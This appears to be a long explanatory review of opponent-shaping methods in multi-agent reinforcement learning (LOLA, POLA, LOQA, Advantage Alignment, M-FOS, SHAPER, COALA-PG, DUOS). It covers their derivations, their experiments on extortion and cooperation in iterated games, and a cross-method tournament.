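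### Why LOLA cooperates when it looks only a short way ahead

Two LOLA agents learn to cooperate even though neither trains against real naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues trace this to the opponent that each agent simulates, which learns naively but starts from the other agent's current parameters. Because the simulated opponent learns, the agent gains by shaping it. The agent also gains by cooperating, because after one or two steps the simulated opponent still behaves much like the real one, which already reciprocates. The LOLA gradient therefore includes both incentives found in a mixed group.

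With a longer look-ahead, the simulated opponent has time to start cooperating, so it no longer resembles the real one. The agent then learns to exploit an opponent that is already cooperating. To test this, Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents with different numbers of look-ahead steps, using 64 runs. Pairs that looked only a few steps ahead learned to cooperate, while pairs that looked many steps ahead received low rewards.

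Low payoffs could also mean that the agents had learned to defect. To check, the researchers froze a policy from a pair that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, so the policy was extortionate. The original pair did badly because each agent was trying to extort an opponent that wouldn't yield.

Mixing in the ordinary gradient improved the results for agents with a long look-ahead. Agents that looked one or two steps ahead used only the LOLA gradient. The ordinary gradient's share of the mixture was 25 per cent at 3 steps, 40 per cent at 10 and 60 per cent at 20. So LOLA's short look-ahead limits how well it can exploit a naive learner, but also helps two LOLA agents cooperate.

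### Cooperation without naive learners

All of these explanations rely on real or simulated naive learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether ordinary training against varied opponents could replace those learners. The study comes from the same Google research team as the earlier explanation, so it extends that work but does not independently check it.

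Each agent was a recurrent neural network that played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds and remembered the whole game. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agent wasn't told which kind of opponent it had.

In this setup, agents learn on two timescales. Within a game, the network's weights stay fixed, but the agent can use its memory to identify the opponent and adapt to it, which is called in-context learning. Between games, training changes the weights. An agent can therefore act like a naive learner during a game while learning, through training across games, how to influence other agents that adapt in the same way.

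Weis and colleagues used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method that treats the other agent as part of the environment. Their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how games continue. During play, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds and favours actions with higher predicted payoffs. Neither method differentiates through another agent's learning.

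Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. Over 10 runs, Weis and colleagues compared this result with two ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of the setup:

- **No varied opponents.** Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection. For PPI, this ablation also replaced the initial training data with random play, so the missing opponents may not explain the whole difference.
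- **Known opponents.** Agents that received the fixed opponents' probabilities, or a signal that they were facing another learner, also ended in mutual defection.

More information prevented cooperation. An agent that knows its opponent's policy from the start has no need to adapt during the game, so others can't shape it by changing how they play. It can also treat other learners differently from fixed opponents, and so respond separately to incentives that the mixed setup combines. This suggests that cooperation here depends on agents not knowing at first whom they face.

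Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the mechanism separately:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent during the game and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With PPI, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays but more than its opponent got. With A2C it earned about 1.25, though its irregular behaviour looked more like a complicated trick than standard extortion.
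3. They trained two extortioners against each other. During a game, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training then strengthened this change. PPI agents learned to cooperate. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection.

In the full setup, agents that had not finished training also tried to extort each other early in a game, then cooperated more. They mostly defected against fixed opponents whose play didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

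The evidence comes from one two-player game of fixed length. Fully rational players who knew the length would defect in the last round and, reasoning backwards, in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to exploit the ending.

### Is shaping a form of manipulation?

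An agent that shapes others changes what they learn in order to benefit itself, sometimes at their expense. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's strategies as letting a player manipulate and extort opponents, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes M-FOS among its case studies. M-FOS works without access to its opponents' learning rules or payoffs, so opponents can't protect themselves by hiding this information.

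The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* argues that future agents may extort weaker ones by default. M-FOS does so without any special incentive, but some people seem to need one. In research the article cites, a significant minority of players were generous until they received extra rewards for outperforming others.

One reply is that the ability to shape others also makes reciprocity possible. Tit-for-tat and extortion belong to the same family of strategies, and a naive learner comes to cooperate against both because cooperating increases its reward. An opponent can benefit even when it gets the smaller share, as the naive learner does against LOLA.

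Meulemans and colleagues found something similar in CleanUp-lite, where two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Naive agents did more than their share of the cleaning when they played with COALA-PG agents, but they still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the naive learner would have done better against M-FOS by always defecting.

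How shaping affects the other agent depends largely on the shaper's goal. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation when it maximised the average payoff of both players instead of its own. The same technique can therefore produce a fair outcome, but only if someone gives the agent that goal.

The other main reply is that awareness on both sides limits exploitation. Two M-FOS agents earned −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained first against naive learners and then increasingly against other M-FOS agents, which fits Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of how extortion turns into cooperation. An agent may also resist exploitation by refusing to give in. *Outlearning extortioners* finds that such "unbending" strategies can lead a learning extortioner to adopt fairer terms.

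Mutual awareness offers less protection when one side is much more capable. LOLA agents account for their opponents' learning, yet M-FOS still exploits them. Cooperation between equally capable agents isn't guaranteed either. When Lee and colleagues ran the original M-FOS code in the Coin Game, it exploited naive learners even more than in the original study, but only one of three self-play runs reached three quarters of the published score.

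Chicken is a harder case because two agents that try to exploit each other can both lose heavily. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, LOLA drivers soon learned to go straight. This earned them 0.94 against naive learners, close to the maximum of 1, but two LOLA drivers paired with each other kept crashing and averaged −85.96 each.

People can also be extorted. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people learned to cooperate with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortionate programs outperformed generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. This fits Press and Dyson's point that refusing to give in to an extortioner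 makes sense only if the extortioner might change its terms.

Some people punish extortioners even when they lose out by doing so, but the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that none of the artificial opponents M-FOS trained against did, except possibly M-FOS itself. Agents could defend themselves with more sophisticated learning methods, but these need more computing power, which might give wealthier users an advantage. The article also suggests a defence that needs less computing power, in which agents learn to recognise extortion and then stop dealing with the extortioner or report it to a trusted authority.

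## How can an agent shape others without seeing inside them?

M-FOS extorts its opponents without access to their payoffs or learning rules. LOLA needs both, along with the opponent's parameters, and looks only one learning step ahead. Later methods remove these requirements a few at a time, but each removal has a drawback. Agents maximise payoffs throughout this section.

### Measuring a step by the change in behaviour

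The result of a gradient step depends on whether an agent stores probabilities or log-odds. If its payoff rises by one point per unit of probability and its learning rate is 0.05, one step from 1/2 reaches 0.55 with probabilities but only about 0.503 with log-odds. LOLA has this problem both in its own gradient step and in the one it predicts for the opponent.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* shows that the way agents store their policies can determine which equilibrium they reach in the IPD. With well-chosen settings, LOLA agents that stored their policies as five ordinary log-odds found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. In a second version, increasing one of the five numbers raised the log-odds of cooperating after being exploited and lowered the other four log-odds by twice as much. These agents could still represent every policy, but they never found tit-for-tat. Neural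 networks have the same problem. Two networks that had different weights but acted identically behaved quite differently after a single LOLA update.

The remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, starts from the same view of a gradient step as CGD, as a trade-off between a straight-line estimate of the gain and a penalty for moving far in parameter space. POLA uses the actual payoff instead of the estimate, and penalises the change in behaviour instead of the change in parameters. Agent 1 chooses new parameters θ₁′ to maximise

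V¹(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β₁D(θ₁, θ₁′)

where θ₂′ is the opponent's predicted response, which maximises

V²(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β₂D(θ₂, θ₂′)

D measures how much a policy's action probabilities change, and β₁ and β₂ set the size of the penalties. In practice, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations where the agent acts.

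These expressions depend on the parameters only through behaviour, so if each maximisation has a single solution, agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. In the example above, a penalty weight of 5 takes the probability to 0.55 however the agent stores it. This also solves LOLA's problem with fitted models of the opponent, because the model only has to match the opponent's behaviour.

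Agents usually can't solve the two maximisations exactly, so they approximate them with repeated gradient steps. When they learn from sampled play, each step needs new simulated games, and the agent still differentiates through the opponent's predicted steps. The approximation is only roughly independent of how the agents represent their policies. POLA also has more settings to tune than LOLA.

When agents used recurrent policies conditioned on the whole history of the game, pairs of LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally, while pairs of POLA agents almost always cooperated. The POLA agents also defected against an opponent that always defected, so they hadn't learned to cooperate with everyone. They did about as well with fitted models of each other as with direct access to each other's parameters.

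### Shaping what the opponent values

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent already favours actions that bring it high rewards. The method doesn't simulate the opponent's learning, so it avoids LOLA's second derivatives.

Let Q²(s, b) be the discounted total payoff that the opponent can expect if it takes action b in situation s. LOQA models the opponent's policy as

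π²(b | s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′)

where the sum runs over all the actions b′ that are available. If cooperating is worth one point more to the opponent than defecting, it cooperates with probability 0.73. If agent 1 can widen that gap to 1.1 points, the probability rises to 0.75.

Agent 1 can widen the gap because Q² depends on how agent 1 will respond. If it rewards cooperation, the opponent's value for cooperating goes up. Its gradient therefore has a second term:

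E[Σₜ A¹ₜ (∇₁log π¹(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁log π²(bₜ | sₜ))]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two agents' actions at time t, and A¹ₜ is agent 1's advantage, the amount by which those actions change what it expects to earn. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second makes the opponent more likely to repeat actions that turned out well for agent 1. To compute the second term, agent 1 needs only the first derivative of Q² with respect to its own parameters, which it can estimate from the game it has just played, using the opponent's payoffs.

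As a result, LOQA needs much less computation than POLA. In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 board, LOQA agents trained for two hours and POLA agents for eight. LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation, and lost only 0.05 per step against an opponent that always defected. Retaliating takes more moves on larger boards, but all LOQA runs still met the strictest of three performance standards on boards up to 6 × 6. POLA and M-FOS did not meet it on any board larger than 3 × 3.

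LOQA makes a stronger assumption about behaviour, namely that the opponent acts on its action values. It can't shape an opponent that doesn't, and it requires a finite list of actions. It also needs those action values, or an estimate of them, and so depends on knowing the opponent's payoffs. If every payoff doubles, the formula predicts that the opponent will react more strongly to the same relative change.

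### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces LOQA's shaping term to a product of the two agents' advantages. It assumes that each agent learns to maximise its own payoff and that the opponent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ²), where β sets how strongly the opponent responds to differences in value. The derivation has four steps, in which γ is the discount factor.

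1. Start from the second term of the gradient, E[Σₜ γᵗA¹ₜ ∇₁log π²(bₜ | sₜ)].
2. Replace log π² with βQ² minus the logarithm of the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This logarithm is the same for every action, and agent 1's advantage averages zero in every situation, so it drops out. What remains is βE[Σₜ γᵗA¹ₜ ∇₁Q²(sₜ, bₜ)]. In words, agent 1 should raise the opponent's value for actions that help agent 1.
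3. Work out how agent 1 can do this. It can't respond to bₜ until the next step, so the derivation counts only its later actions. By the usual policy gradient, ∇₁Q²(sₜ, bₜ) is the expected value of Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗA²ₖ ∇₁log π¹(aₖ | sₖ), where k runs over all times after t. A²ₖ is the opponent's advantage at time k.
4. Substitute this into the expression from step 2 and group the terms by agent 1's later action, which becomes the action at time t.

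The result is

βE[Σₜ γᵗ (Σ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ ∇₁log π¹(aₜ | sₜ)]

where the inner sum now covers all times k before t. It adds up how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. A²ₜ measures how good the current actions are for the opponent. If their product is positive, agent 1 becomes more likely to take the same action in that situation again.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for the opponent, and let β = 0.5 with no discounting. If agent 1's past advantages add up to 2, the shaping term is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. Adding agent 1's own advantage of −0.5 gives +0.5, so agent 1 learns to cooperate in that situation. If the past advantages add up to −2, the shaping term is −1 and the total is −1.5, so agent 1 learns to defect. An agent that can remember past play therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

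Duque and colleagues print the formula with extra powers of γ that give older advantages less weight. The agent can then use an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ(Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ)A²ₜ

The paper's experiments drop this discounting and divide the shaping term by 1 + t. Both versions fit into standard reinforcement learning software and work for continuous actions, such as the size of a bid, where LOQA would have to compute an intractable integral.

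For more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that adds one product for each opponent. Every product contains the same sum of past advantages, so the formula doesn't distinguish opponents who helped the agent from those who harmed it.

An agent using Advantage Alignment still needs its opponent's payoffs to estimate A²ₜ. Duque and colleagues made each agent's valuations public when they tested the method in a bargaining game. They explain that it would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

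### Do earlier methods do the same thing implicitly?

Duque and colleagues argue that LOLA and LOQA implicitly perform Advantage Alignment. The case for LOQA is strong because its shaping term differs from Advantage Alignment's only by a factor of 1 − π²(bₖ | sₖ) on each past advantage. This factor appears because LOQA differentiates only the value of the action the opponent took.

The theorem about LOLA is weaker. It rewrites LOLA's update as a policy gradient that contains products of the two agents' advantages, but the advantages in each product come from different times. It also assumes that the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities are at right angles to each other and have length 1. No ordinary policy satisfies this, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the gradients for different actions can't be independent. The proof also expands LOLA's anticipation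 term, which the original LOLA rule left out, instead of the shaping term.

LOLA's shaping term is still similar, because it also combines the opponent's effect on agent 1 with agent 1's effect on the opponent.

According to another theorem, the Advantage Alignment term is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so it wouldn't move agents away from one. The proof relies on every action an agent plays at an equilibrium being equally good for that agent. But the term depends on how agent 1's action affects the opponent, and actions that are equally good for agent 1 may not be equally good for the opponent.

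The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) provides a counterexample. Two agents are in equilibrium if their reciprocity is exactly at the threshold where each gives up as much by cooperating as it gets back, because neither can gain by changing its strategy. After the opponent cooperates, agent 1's past advantages are positive on average, and cooperating in return benefits the opponent. The shaping term therefore raises agent 1's probability of cooperating after cooperation, and by the same reasoning lowers it after defection. The agents leave the equilibrium, though in this case they become more reciprocal.

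### A game in which each move is a policy

LOLA and POLA simulate a few of the opponent's learning steps, while LOQA and Advantage Alignment simulate none. Garcia Segura and colleagues distinguish methods that build the opponent's update into the agent's learning rule from methods that learn from experience how to influence that update. The second approach can look much further ahead.

Lu and colleagues set it up as a game about learning, the meta-game, played on top of the ordinary game:

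- The state consists of both agents' current policies.
- A move is the agent's choice of policy for the next episode of the ordinary game.
- The reward is the agent's total payoff in that episode.
- After each episode the opponent updates its policy, which produces the next state.

One step of the meta-game thus contains a full round of the opponent's learning. The agent maximises its total payoff over a run of M rounds:

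V¹(θ₁⁽¹⁾, θ₂⁽¹⁾) + … + V¹(θ₁⁽ᴹ⁾, θ₂⁽ᴹ⁾)

An agent can accept a loss in round 5 if this changes the opponent's learning enough to make up for the loss by round 50. Meulemans and colleagues show that several other methods solve special cases of this problem. LOLA, for instance, looks one round ahead from the current policies and takes a single gradient step.

M-FOS trains a neural network to play the meta-game by trial and error, without differentiating through the opponent's learning. It uses either a policy gradient or a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the highest-scoring networks. In the IPD results given earlier, M-FOS scored above the mutual-cooperation reward against both naive learners and LOLA. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, it also did so against M-MAML, a method that learns a good starting policy and then updates it naively.

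But in these experiments M-FOS had access to the opponent's policy. Its network received both agents' cooperation probabilities as input before choosing its next policy, and Lu and colleagues computed the payoffs exactly. The results therefore show that an agent can shape a learner without knowing the learner's payoffs or learning rule, but not that it can do so from observed actions alone. In the Coin Game, where policies are neural networks, M-FOS had only records of past play.

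The meta-game also avoids the regress of agents modeling each other's models. Two M-FOS agents are just learners in a larger general-sum game. That game has the usual problems of unstable learning and multiple equilibria, so Lu and colleagues began training with naive opponents.

### One memory instead of two networks

M-FOS uses one network to play the current episode and another to track the opponent's learning and guide the first network's play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two kinds of memory involved. *History* covers events in the current episode, which an agent needs in order to retaliate. *Context* covers events in earlier episodes, which reveal how the opponent is learning.

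SHAPER uses one recurrent network to store information from both the current episode and earlier ones. An ordinary agent clears its memory after each episode, but SHAPER clears it only when the opponent's whole learning run ends. It can therefore detect a change in the opponent and respond before its own weights change. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent that keeps learning will find the best reply to any fixed policy, so an agent without memory across episodes can do no better than choose at random.

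SHAPER trains with evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the network's weights and move the weights towards the changes that produced a higher payoff over a complete run. This needs no derivatives, but it does not identify which actions led to the higher payoff.

Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER against naive learners in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where agents move around a grid and cooperation takes a sequence of actions. The table gives average payoffs per episode over 100 runs. The Good Shepherd is a simpler method that keeps a single policy while the opponent learns and has no memory beyond what it observes in the game.

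| Method | Shaping agent | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| M-FOS, policy gradient | 7.4 | 7.3 |

In the Coin Game, however, the Good Shepherd earned 5.4 and SHAPER 4.6. Khan and colleagues conclude that simple strategies are enough to shape opponents there, which makes the game a poor test of these methods.

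M-FOS earned twice as much reward in the grid game when trained with evolution strategies as when trained with a policy gradient, even though a policy gradient uses more information about each episode. Meulemans and colleagues identify an error in the M-FOS gradient that could explain at least part of the difference.

### How to credit an action for what it teaches

The error concerns opponents that learn from a batch of games. One game is usually too noisy to learn from, so a reinforcement learner typically plays B games in parallel and makes one update based on their average. The shaping agent then plays B parallel series of games against the same learner. Its actions in one series affect the others only after the learner updates, because every series then continues with the updated opponent.

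Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), takes this into account. The agent maximises its total payoff over the opponent's learning run, averaged over the B series. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective is

E[Σ ∇log π(a | h) · (C/B + (F₁ + … + F_B)/B)]

The sum covers every action a that the agent takes in any series, and h is everything the agent observed in that series before taking a. C is what the agent goes on to earn in the current game of that series, and F₁ to F_B are what it earns in all later games of each series.

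The proof applies the standard policy gradient to all B series together, which credits each action with every later payoff in every series. Payoffs from the other series' current games then drop out, because the action can't affect them and so their contribution averages to zero.

To illustrate the weights, let B = 16 and suppose that cooperating once lowers the agent's earnings in the current game by 1 point. If the agent cooperated once in each of the 16 games, the opponent would learn enough to raise the agent's later earnings by 3 points in every series, for a net gain of 2 points per series.

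**Averaging future payoffs over the batch.** A single cooperative action provides only a sixteenth of the lesson, so it raises later earnings by 3/16 of a point in each of the 16 series. Counting only the series in which the agent acted would miss the equal gains in the other 15. The average of F₁ to F₁₆ includes all 16 gains and rises by 3/16.

The objective averages over B = 16 series, so the current payoff is divided by B, and losing 1 point in one series lowers the objective by 1/16. Each cooperative action then raises the objective by a net 3/16 − 1/16 = 2/16.

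Summing the gradient terms gives the 16 actions a combined effect of 16 × 2/16 = 2, the correct net gain. Averaging them, as is usual in reinforcement learning, would leave only 2/16. Each action affects the opponent's update less as the batch size B grows, so with averaging the learning signal would shrink toward zero.

M-FOS averages the future payoffs in the same way but doesn't divide the current payoff by B. In the example, it gives each cooperative action a value of −1 + 3/16, or about −0.81, so it discourages an action that is worth taking. The current game counts 16 times too much relative to the future, and the error grows with the batch size. An ordinary policy gradient that treats the 16 series as separate has the same imbalance.

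Meulemans and colleagues' experiments in the iterated prisoner's dilemma are consistent with this analysis. Against naive learners, agents trained with the M-FOS gradient defected from the start, while COALA-PG agents first shaped their opponents to cooperate and then exploited them. In mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents, those using the M-FOS gradient all ended up defecting. When one COALA-PG agent and one M-FOS agent trained together alongside naive learners, the two cooperated and each scored about 0.85, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

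Lu and colleagues don't state how M-FOS handles batches, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its gradient from the published code. They also gave both methods the same single-network design as SHAPER. The comparison therefore tests the gradient formula, not the complete original system. It doesn't undermine M-FOS's earlier results in the IPD, because those used exact payoffs.

COALA-PG can also estimate a gradient close to LOLA's without second derivatives, provided that the agent's policy depends only on the current game and the simulated naive learners start from the real opponent's parameters. LOLA calculates how its actions change the opponent's update, while COALA-PG measures this effect by playing many games. Meulemans and colleagues note that LOLA's calculation gives more detailed information if the agent has an accurate model of the opponent, but can do harm if the model is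 wrong.

An agent needs a lot of training to measure its influence on other learners. In the IPD experiment with only naive opponents, COALA-PG trained for 3,000 iterations with 128 opponents in each, or 384,000 separate learning runs. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 parallel games, for a total of about 123 million games. COALA-PG doesn't need to know an opponent's learning rule, but someone has to supply many similar learners for it to train with, because it learns to shape the kinds of learner it meets in training.

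### What each method requires

The table compares the methods in their standard forms. M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG also need the training opponents just described. A convergence guarantee here means a proof that the agents' learning settles.

| Method | What it must know about the opponent | Derivatives | How far it looks ahead | Convergence guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Payoffs, learning rule, and parameters or a fitted model | First and second | One learning step; several with LOLA-DiCE | None in general; can leave stable fixed points |
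| SOS | Same as LOLA | First and second | One learning step | Local, near stable fixed points where H is invertible, for small α |
| CGD | Payoffs and parameters; assumes the opponent also uses CGD | First and mixed second | One joint step, without shaping | Local, in zero-sum games under conditions on curvature |
| COLA | Payoffs and parameters; assumes the opponent uses the matching update | First and second | One learning step, predicted consistently | None in general; linear solutions converge in the spiralling game |
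| POLA | Payoffs, and the policy or any model that behaves like it | First and second | One proximal update, approximated by several gradient steps | None |
| LOQA | Action values, or payoffs from which to estimate them | First | The rest of the current game; no learning steps | None |
| Advantage Alignment | Payoffs, to estimate advantages | First | The rest of the current game; no learning steps | None |
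| M-FOS | Current policy in matrix games; only past play in the Coin Game | First, or none with a genetic algorithm | A whole learning run | None |
| SHAPER | Only past play | None | A whole learning run | None |
| COALA-PG | Only past play, and the batch size during training | First | A whole learning run | None; its gradient estimate is correct on average |

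## How do the methods compare in tournaments, larger games and language models?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent faced either a copy of itself or an opponent like those it had trained against. Agents built by different people would also meet opponents that use unfamiliar methods. Lee and colleagues provide the broadest test of this in a set of tournaments from November 2026, in which each method plays all the others. Their paper also introduces a method called Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). Agents maximise payoffs throughout this section.

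### A learning rule found by training

LOLA uses a mathematically derived learning rule. For DUOS, Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to act as the learning rule for a second network, which represents the agent's policy.

In the games with two actions, agents play matches of 20 rounds and learn between matches. After each match, the rule receives four facts about each of the five situations that an agent with one round of memory can be in: how often it occurred, how often the opponent cooperated in it, the agent's probability of cooperating, and the agent's average payoff. The rule also receives the agent's payoff table. It then outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating for each situation, and the policy network adjusts to produce that change. Because the rule retains information from earlier matches, it can detect signs of how the opponent is learning, but it never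 receives the opponent's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule on series of 100 matches, called lifetimes, each starting from a random policy. Self-play and naive learners each made up 40 per cent of the training weight, and opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected made up the rest. They added random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforced the changes that led to higher payoffs later in the lifetime, which avoids differentiating through any player's learning. They then trained new opponents to exploit the rule, added them to the mix and continued training, and repeated this six times. In all, each rule trained on about a million lifetimes.

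In self-play, the training objective was the average of the two copies' payoffs, so DUOS learned to cooperate with itself partly by maximising a shared payoff. In a symmetric game, this is the right objective for a rule that expects to meet copies of itself, but it differs from LOLA's, in which each agent maximises only its own payoff.

### The tournament

The five games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), matching pennies, chicken, stag hunt and the Coin Game. In stag hunt, players who both hunt stag get 4 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other, who hunts hare, gets 3. In the first four games, which have two actions, every pairing played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches for each combination of separately trained versions. In the Coin Game, a lifetime had 16 episodes of 16 steps.

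A method's score in a game is its average payoff per round against all entrants except copies of itself. Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. "Fitted model" in the table means the agent estimates its opponent's policy from observed actions. Reciprocator adds a reward tied to the opponent's payoffs. DUOS played chicken and stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the IPD.

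| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean of first four | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LOLA, fitted model | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – | 0.64 | – |
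| POLA, fitted model | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – | 0.51 | – |
| M-FOS, seeing only past play | 0.29 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| COALA-PG | 0.00 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

DUOS has the highest average score, although it won only the IPD. It lost six of its eight pairings in that game, mostly by small margins. In stag hunt it beat all six opponents but came fifth. This is possible because the score measures how much an agent earns, not whether it earns more than its opponent. An agent can beat its opponent in stag hunt only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, which gives up the larger payoff from hunting stag together.

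### Exploiting learners, cooperating with copies

In this version of the IPD, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. When DUOS played a naive learner, both began by cooperating in about half of rounds. By the end of the lifetime, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90, which is less than the learner would have received by always defecting.

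This differs from Press and Dyson's fixed extortion, in which the opponent is better off cooperating. Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final policy was enough on its own by starting new lifetimes in which DUOS used that policy from the first match and never changed it. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37 in the last match instead of 4.39. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

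It is less clear why the learner kept cooperating after DUOS had mostly stopped. The learner stores log-odds and takes large steps, so its probability of cooperating may have come so close to 1 that its gradient almost vanished, which would make it slow to change.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over a lifetime, and in 99.8 per cent at the end of it. Versions of DUOS trained separately cooperated about as well, so the cooperation doesn't seem to depend on a convention specific to one training run. But DUOS didn't cooperate this well with most other learning-aware methods. Its average payoff was between 1.3 and 1.9 against M-FOS, SHAPER, POLA and COALA-PG, well below the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation.

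### How the older methods did

LOLA came second to DUOS in the IPD, averaging 1.96 per round compared with 2.18. Much of that gap comes from games against one opponent, the naive learner. Without those games, DUOS would average 1.93 and LOLA 1.83.

LOLA was also the method most likely to bring about cooperation when paired with a different method. Both agents averaged more than 2 per round in only three of the 36 pairings of different methods in the IPD, and those three paired LOLA with the naive learner, Reciprocator and DUOS. The naive learner earned 2.60 against LOLA, which earned 2.90, but only 1.08 against M-FOS, which earned 3.88.

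M-FOS exploited LOLA in the original experiments, but there it had trained against LOLA. The M-FOS agent in the tournament had trained only against naive learners. It earned 1.66 to LOLA's 1.53, so neither agent did well.

Training only against naive learners did the most harm in chicken. In this version, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. SHAPER and M-FOS had learned to go straight, which earned them about 3.9 against a naive learner. Against each other they mostly crashed, and earned 0.26 and 0.06. The M-FOS entrant had trained without the later stage in which M-FOS agents face each other. In the IPD, agents that went through that stage averaged 2.99 against each other, slightly more than two copies of DUOS did.

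DUOS also crashed against these drivers, because its rule from the IPD doesn't give way. Lee and colleagues then trained a version on chicken itself, and it learned to swerve against drivers who went straight. This raised its average from 1.81 to 2.11 in a tournament without SHAPER, but it fell from first place to third because giving way helped its opponents even more. M-FOS's average, for example, rose from 1.60 to 2.31. The new version was also much easier to exploit. Refusing to yield had lowered DUOS's payoff but improved its rank, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean a good outcome.

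In an earlier tournament, in 2018, Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA against four kinds of learner from the literature: a simple Q-learner, a Q-learner that also tracks the opponent's actions, a policy hill-climber, and a variant of the hill-climber that learns faster when it is losing. Each pairing played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average in the IPD and finished near the middle in matching pennies. It had exact gradients, and none of its opponents tried to shape what others learned. Its second place in 2026 is stronger evidence because it had to infer its opponents' policies and several of them were shapers.

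### How much does the ranking mean?

DUOS's overall lead depends on chicken. Average scores in that game ranged only from 1.34 to 1.56, and rescaling stretched this range to run from 0 to 1. SHAPER earned 0.17 per round less than DUOS, but its rescaled score was 0.03 to DUOS's 0.83. Over the other four games, SHAPER has the highest average, 0.88 to 0.81.

A method's rank also depends on which other methods enter the tournament. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to chicken and stag hunt after computing the first scores. In chicken, this moved DUOS from first to third and the naive learner from fourth to second, although neither method had changed.

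The entrants also had different information. M-FOS and the naive learner received the opponent's current policy. Reciprocator received that policy, the opponent's payoffs and 2,048 practice matches before each update. LOLA and POLA had access to the opponent's payoffs but had to estimate its policy, while DUOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG had only observed play to rely on. This disadvantage makes DUOS's result more impressive, but DUOS had trained extensively beforehand, whereas LOLA, POLA and Reciprocator learned from scratch in every lifetime.

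Lee and colleagues ran their own method against versions of the others that they had partly rebuilt. They set pass marks in advance to check whether each version reproduced its published results, and the checks turned up several problems:

- **Advantage Alignment** has no released code for its IPD experiment. Lee and colleagues rebuilt it, but none of six runs reproduced the published behaviour, so they left it out.
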